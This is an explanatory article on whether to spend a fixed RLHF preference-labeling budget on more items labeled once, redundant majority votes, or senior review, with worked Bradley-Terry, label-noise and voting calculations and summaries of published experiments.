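# Spending an annotation budget on redundant labels or expert review

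## The budget choice and the terms it needs

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on people's judgments of their answers. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides the method into three steps. Developers first train a language model that can respond to users' questions. They then collect human preferences and use them to train a reward model, which gives any response a numerical score. Finally, they adjust the language model so that its responses score higher.

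In the second step, people mostly contribute by reading a prompt and two responses and picking the better response. The prompt with its two responses is called a comparison, and the pick is its label. Developers collect these judgments because, as Lambert notes, people find it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one.

Labels cost money and some are wrong, so a team with a fixed budget has to choose how to spend it. It can collect as many comparisons as possible and pay one person to label each (single labeling). It can pay several people to label the same comparison (redundant labels) and keep the answer most of them gave (a majority vote). Or it can pay more experienced people, at a higher price, to label or check fewer comparisons.

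Research on training data has often compared datasets of equal size, which sidesteps this choice. In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) compared datasets of equal cost instead. They trained language models directly on preference data, without a separate reward model, and found that synthetic preferences did well for as little as $200 to $400. Human preferences caught up on helpfulness tasks only at budgets roughly a hundred times larger, and on summarization they never did within the tested range. For a team that has decided to buy human labels, the more relevant finding is that one widely used source of human preferences did substantially worse than another, and the gap remained after duplicates were removed and the domain was restricted.

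### From a comparison to a reward

According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the training record for a comparison usually contains a prompt, the preferred response and the rejected response, but not how many people voted or how sure they were. Some teams ask raters for a graded answer, such as an eight-point scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better", but Lambert reports that they commonly reduce it to a two-way label before training the reward model.

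To turn these records into scores, most developers use a model of paired contests that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Write r(A) for the score of response A and r(B) for the score of response B. The Bradley-Terry model gives the probability that a rater prefers A as

P(A beats B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The sigmoid maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. A gap of zero between the scores gives a probability of one half, a gap of 2 gives 0.88, and a gap of −2 gives 0.12. Adding the same constant to every score changes none of the probabilities, because they depend only on the gap.

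Training then looks for scores that make the recorded choices as probable as possible. In practice it minimizes a loss, which for one comparison is

loss = −log sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected)),

with log the natural logarithm. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the whole procedure as logistic regression on reward differences, which is to say an ordinary statistical classifier whose input is the gap between two scores.

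Bradley and Terry's model suits contests in which each player plays many times. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) contrasts reward modeling with a public arena that ranked 130 chatbots using more than 1.7 million comparisons, over 26,000 per chatbot on average. In reward modeling, a given response typically appears in only one comparison, so the reward model cannot estimate each response's score separately. It has to learn, across many different comparisons, which features of a response go with being chosen. This makes single labeling plausible, since correct labels on similar comparisons can offset a wrong label on one of them.

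### What one wrong label does

Suppose the reward model scores response A two points above response B, and A really is better. If the rater picks A, the loss is −log(0.881), or 0.13. If the rater picks B by mistake, the record lists B as chosen, so the gap becomes −2 and the loss is −log(0.119), or 2.13. The two losses differ by exactly 2, the size of the original gap.

Training updates depend on the slope of the loss rather than its size. At a gap of 2, the slope with respect to the gap is 1 − 0.881 = 0.119 with the correct label, which pushes the two scores slightly further apart. With the flipped label the slope is 0.881, which pushes them together about 7.4 times as hard. For a gap of any size g this ratio is e^g, or about 2.7 at a gap of 1 and about 20 at a gap of 3. A wrong label therefore does the most damage where the reward model is already confident and right.

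If a share q of many similar comparisons carry the correct label, and the reward model can fit any gap to them, the pulls from correct and incorrect labels cancel when sigmoid(gap) = q. The gap therefore settles at log(q / (1 − q)), which is 2.2 with 90% correct labels, 1.4 with 80%, and 0.85 with 70%. The errors shrink the gap, but the better response still scores higher. Below 50%, the gap becomes negative. If only 30% of the labels on some type of comparison are correct, the gap settles at −0.85 and the reward model ranks the worse response higher, however many such comparisons the team buys.

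The kind of error matters as well as the amount. A random error is a mistake that another rater would probably not repeat on the same item, such as a misclick or a lapse of attention at the end of a shift. A systematic error is one that most ordinary raters make on the same item, so a majority vote cannot remove it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* warns that a labeler may reward confidence even when the answer is wrong, which is a likely source of systematic error. One rater who does this adds noise, but if most raters do it on, say, medical questions, the reward model learns that confident medical answers are good.

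Sun and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, rewards estimated with the Bradley-Terry model approach the true ones (up to an additive constant) as comparisons accumulate. But this result doesn't cover a bias that most raters share. The derivation treats each rater's judgment as the true value plus a personal bias, and it assumes that the differences between these biases are independent random draws from one fixed distribution centered on zero.

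Label accuracy is the probability that a label matches the reference answer. In *Get Another Label?*, an early study of repeated labeling, Sheng, Provost and Ipeirotis (2008) defined it similarly and assumed for simplicity that it was the same for every item. They expected that in practice raters would differ in quality and make correlated errors, and that items would differ in difficulty.

The definition is also weak for preferences because a reference answer may not exist. Two reasonable people can prefer different responses. Under the Bradley-Terry model, at a true gap of 2, about 12% of raters pick the lower-scored response without making a mistake. The "chosen" response isn't necessarily correct either, since both responses may be wrong, as Lambert points out, and the label then records only which was less bad. Label accuracy measures correctness on questions of arithmetic or drug dosage,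 but on questions of taste it measures agreement with whoever supplied the reference.

### Raters, reviewers and three forms of review

An ordinary rater is a trained or crowdsourced annotator without special expertise in the subject of the prompt. A senior reviewer is a more experienced or expert annotator, whom the team pays more to label or check items. Senior reviewers can be of two kinds. HumanSignal's *How to Review Tasks in Label Studio*, a guide for users of a labeling platform, describes reviewers who know the project's protocols especially well. Label Studio's *Why some training data needs subject-matter experts, not annotators* describes people with knowledge that no written guideline can supply, such as whether a finding on a scan is clinically significant. The first kind can correct a misread instruction, but may well make the same mistake as the ordinary raters on a radiology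 prompt.

Review comes in three forms. In the first, the senior reviewer labels the item without seeing anyone else's answer. This takes the full reading time and produces an independent judgment.

In the second, the reviewer corrects a label that is already visible. HumanSignal's software has buttons to accept a label or to fix and accept it, and Scale AI's *Add Review Levels* describes similar options on its own labeling platform. This seems to save time because agreeing is faster than deciding. But a reviewer who skims and agrees adds little, and HumanSignal's guide tells reviewers to evaluate each task as though they were annotating it from scratch, including verifying every factual statement in a response. Reviewers who follow that advice save little time. The same guide notes that when a project has only one review layer, the reviewed item goes straight into production, so a reviewer's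 mistake can do more damage than a rater's.

The third form is adjudication, in which a senior reviewer settles the label only where raters disagree. *To Annotate More Accurately or to Annotate More* (Dligach, Nielsen and Palmer, 2010) studies a language dataset built this way. Two annotators labeled every instance independently, and a third, more experienced one decided the cases where they differed. *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (2023) uses the word more broadly, for any method of combining several annotations into a single ground truth, which would include a majority vote. The narrower sense is more useful for budgeting because it involves a separate, more expensive worker.

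Adjudication misses mistakes that both raters make, because only disagreements go to the senior reviewer. Label Studio notes that agreement measures consistency rather than correctness, and that non-experts working from the same incomplete instructions can make the same errors. Its owner sells expert recruitment and so has an interest in making this argument, but the logic holds. Label Studio suggests checking the pool's labels against a set of items with expert-verified answers.

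### The cost of an item

These options fit into one formula:

cost per item = c + k × a + s × R.

The preparation cost c is what the team spends on writing the prompt and generating the responses. Each item gets k ordinary labels, and each label costs a. A senior reviewer sees a share s of the items, and each review costs R. The number of items is the budget divided by the cost per item.

The first two terms come from Sheng and colleagues, who wrote the cost of an item as proportional to ρ + k, where ρ is the preparation cost divided by the label price. *Labels or Preferences?* (2026) uses a similar constraint for two kinds of human judgment. A preference costs 1 unit, a preference together with the true outcome costs more, and the total must stay within the budget.

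Each plan is then a choice of k and s. The table uses invented figures, with a label costing 1 unit, a review costing 4 and a budget of 12,000. It shows how many items each plan pays for when preparation is free and when it costs 10 units per item.

| Plan | k | s | Items if c = 0 | Items if c = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single labeling | 1 | 0 | 12,000 | 1,091 |
| Three redundant labels | 3 | 0 | 4,000 | 923 |
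| Senior reviewer labels from scratch | 0 | 1 | 3,000 | 857 |
| Senior reviewer checks every ordinary label | 1 | 1 | 2,400 | 800 |
| Two labels, senior reviewer adjudicates 15% | 2 | 0.15 | 4,615 | 952 |

If preparing an item is free, single labeling covers three times as many items as triple labeling on the same budget. If preparing an item costs ten times as much as a label, single labeling covers only 18% more.

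The last row is a mixed plan, in which only selected items get a second look. Mixed plans differ in how they select those items. Under adjudication, s is the rate at which raters disagree. Dligach and colleagues had a disagreement rate of 14%, and an adjudication cost them 1.2 times as much as a label, so each finished instance cost about 2.2 labels. Other teams choose s directly. Scale AI distinguishes reviews, which every task must pass (s = 1), from audits, for which it recommends a sample of 10 to 20%. Kognic's *Two-tier review*, documentation for a third annotation platform, describes the setting as a probability, so at 20% each item has a one-in-five chance of going to a reviewer. A random sample will catch some of the mistakes that raters share, which adjudication never does, but the reviewer spends most of the time on labels that were already correct.

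The formula leaves some things out. R depends on the form of review, since a reviewer who labels from scratch may need more time than one who corrects a visible label. Recruiting, training and writing guidelines also cost money. Dligach and colleagues treated those costs as fixed and equal across plans, but conceded that they might not be. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) asked for three to five labels per comparison, then dropped the comparisons on which their annotators disagreed too much. When items are dropped like this, the cost of each item kept is the cost per item divided by the share kept.

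Older work often set preparation cost near zero. Dligach and colleagues were considering text from the web, which is practically free to download, but a comparison needs a person to write a prompt and a model to generate two responses. According to Lambert, teams also prefer responses from the model they are training or a closely related one, so old pairs lose value and the team has to generate new ones. Generating responses may be cheap, but a good prompt from a specialist may not be. In conversational data, the person who writes the prompts often labels the responses in the same sitting, which makes the costs of writing and labeling hard to separate.

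Each quantity in this account could change which plan is best. If ordinary labels are already accurate, extra labels and reviews have few mistakes to correct, and the money may be better spent on new items. The more a team spends preparing each item, the smaller the share of the budget it saves by labeling items only once. The price ratio R/a is the number of ordinary labels the team gives up for each review. The kind of error also matters, because more ordinary raters can outvote a random mistake but will mostly repeat a systematic one, so correcting it takes someone who does not share it.

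## What probability theory says about votes and experts

Suppose several ordinary raters label the same comparison. Each is right with probability p, and a mistake by one makes a mistake by another no more likely. With three raters, the majority is right when all three are right, which has probability p³, or when exactly two are. Exactly two can be right in three ways, each with probability p²(1 − p), so the accuracy of the vote is

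q = p³ + 3p²(1 − p).

At p = 0.7 that is 0.343 + 0.441 = 0.784. Sheng and colleagues give the formula for any odd number of raters, 2N + 1. It adds up the probabilities of all outcomes in which at most N of them are wrong:

q = Σ C(2N+1, i) × p^(2N+1−i) × (1 − p)^i, for i from 0 to N,

where C(2N+1, i) is the number of ways to pick the i raters who are wrong.

| Accuracy of each rater | 1 vote | 3 votes | 5 votes | 9 votes |
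|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.73 |
| 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.84 | 0.90 |
| 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.999 |

With raters who are right 70% of the time, the first two extra votes add about eight points of accuracy and the next two add five. *Minority Reports* (2025) shows that once there are many votes, each further pair multiplies the remaining error by roughly 4p(1 − p), where p is the raters' accuracy. This factor is 0.36 for raters at 0.9, 0.84 at 0.7 and 0.96 at 0.6, so extra votes reduce error most slowly when raters are least accurate.

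Much of the money also goes to votes that change nothing. Three raters who are each right with probability 0.7 split two to one on 63% of items. After a split, the majority label is right with probability 0.7, the same as a single label, because two of the three votes cancel. The whole gain comes from the other 37% of items, where the raters are unanimous and right 93% of the time. A team can save some of this money by asking two raters first and a third only if they disagree. This gives the same result as three votes and takes 2.42 labels per item on average.

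The table also overstates the accuracy of voting if some items are harder than others. Suppose raters are right 90% of the time on half the items and guess on the other half. Their average accuracy is still 0.7, but a majority vote of nine reaches only 0.75, because it is still right only half the time on the items where raters guess. *Don't Label Twice* (Dorner and Hardt, 2024), a paper on labeling test sets, proves more generally that if raters' accuracy is above one half on every item, then for a given average accuracy, the vote does best when all items are equally hard.

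### When one rater beats three

Raters differ too. Sheng and colleagues work out the case of three raters with accuracies p − d, p and p + d. The accuracy of their majority vote is

q = −2p³ + 2pd² + 3p² − d².

Rearranged, this is 3p² − 2p³ (the vote of three equal raters) plus (2p − 1)d². So for p above one half, spreading the raters out raises the vote's accuracy a little, but it raises the best rater's accuracy much more. At p = 0.7, the vote has accuracy 0.784 + 0.4d² and the best rater has 0.7 + d. The two are equal at d = 0.087, so once the best rater is more than about nine points ahead of the middle one, adding the other two votes makes the label less accurate.

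With d = 0.2, for example, the raters' accuracies are 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. Their vote is right 80% of the time, while the best rater alone is right 90% of the time with a third as many labels. The vote beats the best rater only when d is below about 0.05 at p = 0.6, or about 0.10 at p = 0.8.

The team has to know who the best rater is, and with a pool of crowdworkers it usually doesn't at the start. When it pays more for a senior reviewer, it believes it knows, so the formula is a reason not to count the reviewer's answer as one of three equal votes.

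### What a noisy label is worth

Accuracy per item is only half of the budget question, since the money spent on extra votes could have bought more items. Comparing the two requires a common unit. A convenient one is the clean label, meaning a label that is certain to be right, and a useful approximation is that

n labels of accuracy q are worth about n(2q − 1)² clean labels.

A label with a 0.7 probability of being correct then counts as 0.16 of a clean label, one with a 0.9 probability counts as 0.64, and a coin flip counts for nothing.

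The source is a theorem by Angluin and Laird, whose work on random label flips dates from 1988. Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, restates and proves it. A learner has a finite list of H candidate rules, one of which is exactly right, and it picks the rule that disagrees with the fewest training labels. The rule it picks has an error rate below ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, if the number of labels m satisfies

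m ≥ 2 ln(2H/δ) / (ε² (2q − 1)²).

Only the factor (2q − 1)² depends on the labels' accuracy. When it falls to 0.16, the learner needs 1/0.16, or 6.25, times as many labels for the same guarantee.

The square arises because noise shrinks the measured difference between a correct rule and a bad one. With clean labels, the correct rule disagrees with none of them, and a rule that is wrong on 10% of items disagrees with 10%. If 30% of the labels are flipped at random, the correct rule disagrees with 30% of them, and the bad rule with 0.30 + 0.10 × 0.4, or 34%. The difference has shrunk from ten points to four. Measuring a rate twice as precisely takes four times as many observations, so shrinking the difference to 0.4 of its original size multiplies the number of labels needed by 1/0.4².

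The theorem's assumptions only partly match how a reward model is trained. It assumes two possible labels, which fits comparisons. It also assumes that every label has the same chance of being wrong, that this chance is below one half, and that mistakes are independent of one another and of the item. It assumes that the right rule is on the list and that the learner can find the rule that disagrees with the fewest labels. A neural network is instead trained by small steps on a smooth loss. The number of labels the theorem gives is sufficient, but the learner may need fewer.

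The last point matters most for very good labels. If the labels are perfectly clean, the learner can discard any rule that makes even one mistake, and the number of labels it needs grows with 1/ε rather than 1/ε². The approximation therefore probably undervalues labels that are close to perfect. *Boundary Mass in Feature Space as a Label-Budget Diagnostic for Representations* (2026) gives a lower bound on the number of labels any method needs to reliably tell two classifiers apart. In its formula, a label with error rate η counts for (1 − 2η) log((1 − η)/η), which grows without limit as η approaches zero. By that measure, a label that is 90% accurate is worth 5.2 labels that are 70% accurate, compared with 4 under (2q − 1)².

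### Free items, costly items and the price of a reviewer

If items cost nothing to prepare, single labeling gets almost 50% more value from each label than a three-vote majority when labels are 70% accurate. At that accuracy, a single label is worth 0.16 of a clean one. A three-vote majority has accuracy 0.784 and is worth 0.568², or 0.32, but it takes three labels, so each contributes 0.11.

Collecting one label per item is also better at every other accuracy. Dorner and Hardt show that three votes per item multiply 2q − 1 by 1 + 2q(1 − q), where q is now the accuracy of one rater. This factor is at most 1.5, but it would have to exceed √3, about 1.73, to make up for covering a third as many items.

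A learner that treats unanimous items as more certain than split ones does better than the plain vote. By the same approximation, three labels on an item are then worth 0.37, or 0.12 per label, which is still below 0.16.

Preparation cost changes the result. As before, let ρ be the cost of preparing an item divided by the price of one ordinary label. An item with one label costs ρ + 1 and an item with three costs ρ + 3. Three votes are the better purchase when

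0.32 / (ρ + 3) > 0.16 / (ρ + 1),

which holds once ρ exceeds 0.97. So at 0.7, three votes win as soon as preparing an item costs about as much as one label. The break-even point rises with the quality of the raters, to 1.7 labels at accuracy 0.8 and 4.1 at 0.9, since good raters leave the vote less to correct. If the team buys the third label only after a disagreement, the break-even point at 0.7 drops to about 0.4.

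Stopping early has also helped in an experiment. *Fine-tuning Vision Classifiers On A Budget* (2024) gave ten simulated labelers a budget of 15,000 labels, estimated each one's accuracy, and stopped buying labels for an image once its label was certain enough. With this method, the budget covered about 50% more images in one setting and about 23% more in another.

The same arithmetic gives a ceiling for the price of a senior reviewer who labels from scratch. A reviewer with accuracy 0.9 produces labels worth 0.64 each. If a review costs x ordinary labels, it matches single labeling when

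0.64 / (ρ + x) = 0.16 / (ρ + 1), so x = 4 + 3ρ.

If items cost nothing to prepare, a review is worth up to the price of four ordinary labels. That limit rises to seven labels if preparing an item costs as much as one label, and to 34 if it costs as much as ten. The next table shows how many clean labels' worth of data a budget of 1,000 ordinary labels buys. It assumes that raters are 70% accurate and that the reviewer is 90% accurate and charges the price of four labels per item.

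| Plan | ρ = 0 | ρ = 1 | ρ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 vote | 160 | 80 | 15 |
| 3 votes | 108 | 81 | 25 |
| 5 votes | 91 | 76 | 30 |
| 9 votes | 72 | 64 | 34 |
| 1 reviewer at a price of 4 | 160 | 128 | 46 |

The ceiling of 34 is misleading, though, because it compares the reviewer with single labeling, which is a poor plan when items are that expensive. Nine ordinary votes reach the reviewer's accuracy of 0.90. If mistakes are independent, it is therefore not worth paying the reviewer more than the price of about nine labels per item, whatever the preparation cost. Paying the price of twenty or thirty labels makes sense only if the reviewer catches mistakes that nine ordinary raters would miss.

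### Mistakes that raters share

Everything so far assumes that each rater is more likely right than wrong on every item. Suppose instead that ordinary raters share a mistaken view on 15% of items, and that each rater picks the right response 20% of the time on those items and 80% of the time on the rest. A single label then has an accuracy of 0.71, close to the 0.7 in the earlier examples.

| Votes per item | Other items (85%) | Items with the shared mistake (15%) | All items |
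|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.71 |
| 3 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.78 |
| 5 | 0.94 | 0.06 | 0.81 |
| 9 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.84 |
| Unlimited | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.85 |

The accuracy of the combined vote levels off at 85%. This is hard to notice with three votes, where accuracy is 78% and raters with the same average accuracy but purely random mistakes would reach 80%. With nine votes, the figures are 84% and 91%.

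The total understates the problem in the middle column. On the affected items, one label in five is correct with single labeling, but almost none are correct with nine votes, so the team has paid nine times as much per item for labels that are wrong more often.

A reviewer who doesn't share the mistake and has a 0.9 chance of being right on each item is more accurate than any number of votes from this pool, so the limit of nine labels no longer holds. Sending the reviewer only the items that raters disagree on recovers part of this benefit. Two raters from this pool agree on the wrong answer on 64% of the affected items, and the reviewer never sees those. Even if the reviewer is perfect, the finished labels are 87% accurate under this approach.

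Labels can have a low overall error rate and still be unreliable on one type of item. Diochnos presents an older result by Kearns and Li in which an adversary corrupts a small share of the training data, concentrating on the rare cases where two candidate rules differ. If the rules differ on a share ε of cases, corrupting ε/(1 + ε) of the data makes them impossible to tell apart. Their adversary may alter items as well as labels, but altering labels alone is enough for a similar effect. If raters are right only half the time on a type of question that makes up 5% of the items, their overall accuracy could still be 97.5%, but a learner could not work out the right answers to that type of question from any number of their labels.

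For reward models, the difference between random and shared mistakes appears in the gaps between scores. Let P be the probability that a rater who makes no slip prefers response A, and let a share η of labels flip at random afterwards. *Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models* (2026), which concerns reward models that score the individual steps of an answer, writes the probability that the recorded label favors A as

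η + (1 − 2η)P.

With 20% of labels flipped, a true gap of 1 between two scores shrinks to 0.57, a gap of 2 to 0.99 and a gap of 4 to 1.32. Large gaps shrink the most, but the ranking stays the same as long as the flip rate η is below 0.5. Diochnos proves that random flips also leave the expected order of good and bad classifiers unchanged.

Majority voting, by contrast, widens reward gaps. Under the Bradley-Terry model, when the true gap is 1, a single rater picks the better response 73% of the time and a majority of three picks it 82%. A reward model trained on the majority labels will learn a gap of about 1.5. On a question of taste, the vote therefore exaggerates a mild preference.

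A bias that raters share, by contrast, can change which response ranks higher. Suppose raters add 1.5 points to any response that sounds confident. A careful response that is truly 1 point better then looks half a point worse, and raters pick it only 38% of the time. With three votes per item, the majority picks it 32% of the time, so the reward model learns a stronger preference for the confident one. A careful response that is 3 points better still wins. The bias therefore reverses only close comparisons, and a handful of obvious test items would not reveal it.

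### Weighting raters by estimated accuracy

A majority vote weights every rater equally. In 1979 Dawid and Skene proposed a model that estimates how reliable each rater is and weights the votes accordingly. *Learning From Noisy Singly-labeled Data* (Khetan, Lipton and Anandkumar, 2017) describes the model using a confusion matrix for each rater, which gives the probability that the rater assigns label s to an item whose true label is k. The model assumes that these probabilities do not vary among items with the same true label.

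Given the confusion matrices, Bayes' rule turns any set of votes into a probability for each possible true label. For each label, it multiplies how common the label is by the probability that each rater would give their vote if that label were true, then rescales the results to sum to one. If there are two equally common labels and a rater has the same accuracy p on both, their vote gets a weight of log(p/(1 − p)). The weight is 2.2 for a rater with accuracy 0.9, 0.85 for one with accuracy 0.7, and zero for one who guesses.

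If a reviewer with accuracy 0.9 picks A and two ordinary raters with accuracy 0.7 pick B, the weights are 2.2 for A and 1.7 for B. A is right with probability 0.62, although a majority vote would choose B. A third ordinary rater choosing B would outweigh the reviewer. With the earlier trio at 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, the weighted vote always follows the best rater and is right 90% of the time, compared with 80% for the plain vote.

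The team has to estimate these accuracies, as Dawid and Skene did with a procedure called expectation maximization (EM). EM first treats the majority vote as the truth and scores each rater against it. It then recomputes the probable true labels using those scores as weights, scores the raters again, and repeats until the estimates stabilize. EM requires a record of who gave each label, and several raters must have labeled the same items. With one label per item, that label is the majority vote, so EM scores every rater as perfect.

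Khetan and colleagues get around this by training a classifier on the single noisy labels, treating its predictions as provisionally correct, and measuring how often each rater agrees with them. A careful rater will agree more often than one who clicks at random, provided each has labeled enough items. They then retrain the classifier, weighting each possible label by its estimated probability.

With this method, they prove that one label per item is best when the number of labels is fixed, items are free, and raters are at least 82.5% accurate. The proof assumes two equally common classes and many annotations.

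That threshold seems to conflict with the approximation above, under which single labeling is better at every accuracy if items are free. They differ because in Khetan and colleagues' error bound for single labels, the number of labels needed grows as 1/(2q − 1)⁴ instead of 1/(2q − 1)², which makes noisy single labels look worse. The actual error can be lower than the bound, and in their experiments one label per item was best at much lower accuracies too.

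In those experiments, the best number of labels per image also depended on the learning method. The tests on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten categories, used simulated raters, of whom one in five was reliable and the rest answered at random. With weights from standard EM, results improved as the number of labels per image rose from one to five, even though that meant labeling a fifth as many images, but one label per image was best with Khetan and colleagues' own method.

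They then used the real crowd labels for MS-COCO, a collection of photographs in which workers had marked the objects present. One label on each of 35,000 images gave better results than several labels on fewer images. Weighting helped modestly on these images. With all nine labels per image, the F1 score (a combined measure of missed and wrongly reported objects, where 1 is perfect) was 0.433 for a plain majority vote, 0.447 for EM and 0.451 for their method, compared with 0.512 for a model trained on the reference labels.

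All of this weighting depends on how well each rater agrees with the consensus, or with a model trained from it. When most raters make the same mistake, the few who get it right look unreliable, and their votes lose weight.

### Choosing between two finished classifiers

The strongest formal result in favor of single labeling is Dorner and Hardt's main theorem. It applies to a team that has a budget of labels for building a test set and wants to find out which of two existing classifiers is slightly more accurate. The team can label many items once, or label fewer items several times and take the majority vote as the reference answer. Dorner and Hardt prove that, once the budget is large enough, one label per item gives the highest probability of picking the better classifier.

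Items on which the classifiers agree contribute nothing to the comparison. On the others, each label counts as a point for one of the two. If label and classifier mistakes are independent, the better classifier's expected lead per item is (2q − 1) times its true advantage, so noise shrinks the lead without reversing it. Voting would enlarge the lead on each item, but not by enough to make up for labeling fewer items. Dorner and Hardt proved this using Cramér's theorem, which describes how quickly the probability of a rare outcome falls as a sample grows. Their proof covers only large budgets, but they also searched nearly five billion smaller configurations numerically and found no exception.

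The theorem allows labels and classifiers to be wrong on the same items. It fails if label errors favor the worse classifier, if voting corrects the labels on exactly the items that favor the better one, or if unlabeled items are expensive. Dorner and Hardt also advise collecting several labels on a small sample first, to find and fix ambiguous instructions before labeling at scale.

A reward model that chooses between two responses is a binary classifier, so the result applies to one part of the work. If test comparisons are cheap to prepare, a team deciding which of two trained reward models to keep should label each comparison once.

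Dorner and Hardt limit their claim to classifiers that have already been trained, so it doesn't show that training comparisons should get one label each. In their setting, a wrong label can only make the score noisier. Training labels shape the model itself, and a flexible model may memorize a wrong one or learn a false pattern from several. The training studies that Dorner and Hardt review have mixed results.

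### Where the formulas stop

The theory predicts that, when items are free, labeling each one once beats voting at any accuracy above one half. Experiments don't always confirm this. In *Quantity vs Quality*, Bertram, Fürnkranz and Müller (2022) began with the problem of comparing poker hands, where the outcome of a single deal is a noisy label for which hand is stronger. They then added controlled noise to MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. As the noise increased, relabeling old examples became more valuable relative to labeling new ones, because the classifier deteriorated when too many of its labels were wrong. Sheng and colleagues found a similar effect with decision trees.

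The likely reason is that the theorem's learner is idealized. It compares whole rules and picks the one that disagrees with the fewest labels, so random errors average out. Actual training doesn't guarantee this, and we can't use the formula to predict the noise level at which a given reward model begins to fit the errors. MNIST also has ten classes rather than two, which the theorem doesn't cover.

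Theory is also inconclusive about how to use redundant labels once the team has them. According to Dorner and Hardt's survey of earlier work, Cheng and colleagues (2022) found that fitting a model to all the separate labels beats fitting it to their majority vote if the model's assumptions are correct. If the assumptions are wrong, fitting to the separate labels can give badly wrong results, and the majority vote is safer. Reward models assume that people choose according to the Bradley-Terry model, which is unlikely to be exactly right.

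The hardest input to obtain is the raters' accuracy, because votes alone may not reveal it. In the example with the shared mistake, raters are 80% right on most items and 20% right on the rest. Any two of them agree 68% of the time on both kinds of item, as do any two raters who are 80% accurate on everything. The two pools look the same from the votes alone, and Dawid and Skene's method would give both the same accuracy estimates. Yet nine votes per item yield labels that are 98% accurate from the pool with uniform accuracy and 84% accurate from the pool with the shared mistake. To learn which pool it has, a team needs reference answers from another source, so it has to spend something on experts before it can calculate whether they are worth the price.

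## Experiments that spend the budget on extra ordinary labels

Sheng and colleagues trained classifiers on single labels and on majority votes, and found that voting sometimes produced better classifiers even when additional items cost nothing. They took 12 datasets of 958 to 8,598 items and reduced each task to a choice between two classes, such as edible and poisonous mushrooms. The labels came from simulated raters, and each label was correct with probability p. The researchers then trained decision trees, which classify an item through a series of questions about its features, and scored them against the true labels of the 30% of items they had held out. Each result is an average over ten random splits of the data.

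### Free items

Two runs on the mushroom data tested two ways to spend further labels, both starting from the same singly labeled items. One plan spent them all on those items and took the majority vote, while the other used each one to label a new item. Voting produced more accurate trees with 100 starting items and raters who were 60% accurate, but labeling new items did better with 50 starting items and raters who were 80% accurate. Results on the other datasets were similar.

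Sheng and colleagues explain the difference with the learning curve, which plots a classifier's accuracy against its number of training items. At a rater accuracy of 0.6, the curve is nearly flat because each new item adds so little information, while better labels on the existing 100 items can improve accuracy a lot. At a rater accuracy of 0.8 and 50 items, the curve is still steep. Repeated votes soon correct almost all 50 labels, after which further votes change nothing, and 50 correct examples are too few to learn the whole task. This second plan is extreme, though, since a team would be unlikely to buy 100 votes on each of 50 items when new items were free.

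The first result is hard to reconcile with the approximation that converts noisy labels into clean ones. The run went up to about 5,100 labels, or 51 votes on each of the 100 items, which makes the majority label about 93% accurate. Under the approximation, those 100 majority labels are equivalent to 73 clean labels, and 5,100 items labeled once are equivalent to 204, but the trees did better with the majority labels.

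*Repeated Labeling Using Multiple Noisy Labelers* (Ipeirotis, Provost and colleagues, 2010), a follow-up by the same group, tested a more realistic plan of adding new items but buying ten labels for each. With items from the mushroom dataset, which were treated as free, and raters who were right 60% of the time, this plan also clearly beat single labeling, although single labeling ran out of items before the end of the run. By the approximation, ten labels on one item should have been worth only a little over half as much as single labels on ten items.

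### Items that cost three labels to prepare

When items cost money to prepare, theory and experiment agree that extra labels can be worth buying. Sheng and colleagues set the preparation cost at three times the price of a label and bought five labels per item. An item under this voting plan costs as much as 3 + 5 = 8 labels, compared with 3 + 1 = 4 under single labeling, so the same budget covers half as many items. If raters have an accuracy of 0.6, five votes raise label accuracy to 0.68. The approximation implies that the voting plan gets about two-thirds more value from the same budget.

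The trees trained on majority labels were more accurate on 11 of the 12 datasets and tied on the other. Their advantage tended to grow with spending, and it also grew with the preparation cost, which Sheng and colleagues varied from one to five times the label price. At a rater accuracy of 0.8, majority voting again improved relative to single labeling as items became more expensive.

They also tried training on the split vote instead of the majority label. An item with three votes for one class and two for the other entered the training set twice, once under each label, weighted by the number of votes for that label. At a rater accuracy of 0.6, this did at least as well as the majority label on every dataset and usually better, but the advantage disappeared at 0.8.

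### Choosing which items to relabel

Equal relabeling gives every item the same number of votes, including items whose label is already settled. Sheng and colleagues therefore tested rules for choosing which items get extra votes. Every item started with three votes from raters who were right 60% of the time, and each rule then repeatedly picked items to receive two more.

Relabeling the items on which raters disagree most helped at first but did worse than equal relabeling in the long run. The rule used a standard measure of disagreement, entropy, which is zero for a unanimous vote and highest for an even split. Suppose an item has 600 votes for "edible" and 400 for "poisonous". Its entropy is high, but the answer is practically certain, because raters who are right 60% of the time will split about 600 to 400 on an edible mushroom. More votes won't reduce the entropy, so the item keeps getting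 relabeled. An item with three matching votes never gets another label, although at this accuracy three matching votes are wrong 23% of the time. As a result, most of the budget ends up going to a small group of items.

A better rule, called label uncertainty, estimates the probability that the current majority is on the wrong side. It starts by assuming that the share of votes "edible" would get from an unlimited pool of raters is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1. It then uses the votes so far to calculate the probability that this share lies on the other side of one half from the current majority. That probability is 0.06 for a vote of three to nil, 0.31 for two to one, and practically zero for 600 to 400.

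The model-uncertainty rule uses model predictions instead of the votes. It trains ten decision trees on the current labels, averages their predicted probabilities, and relabels the items whose average is closest to one half. The combined rule multiplies the two uncertainty scores and takes the square root, so an item gets a low score if either its vote uncertainty or its model uncertainty is low.

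The table shows the accuracy of the final classifiers under each rule, averaged over the whole course of spending. The last column comes from Ipeirotis and colleagues, who repeated the comparison on eight datasets using AUC, the probability that a classifier scores a random positive item higher than a random negative one.

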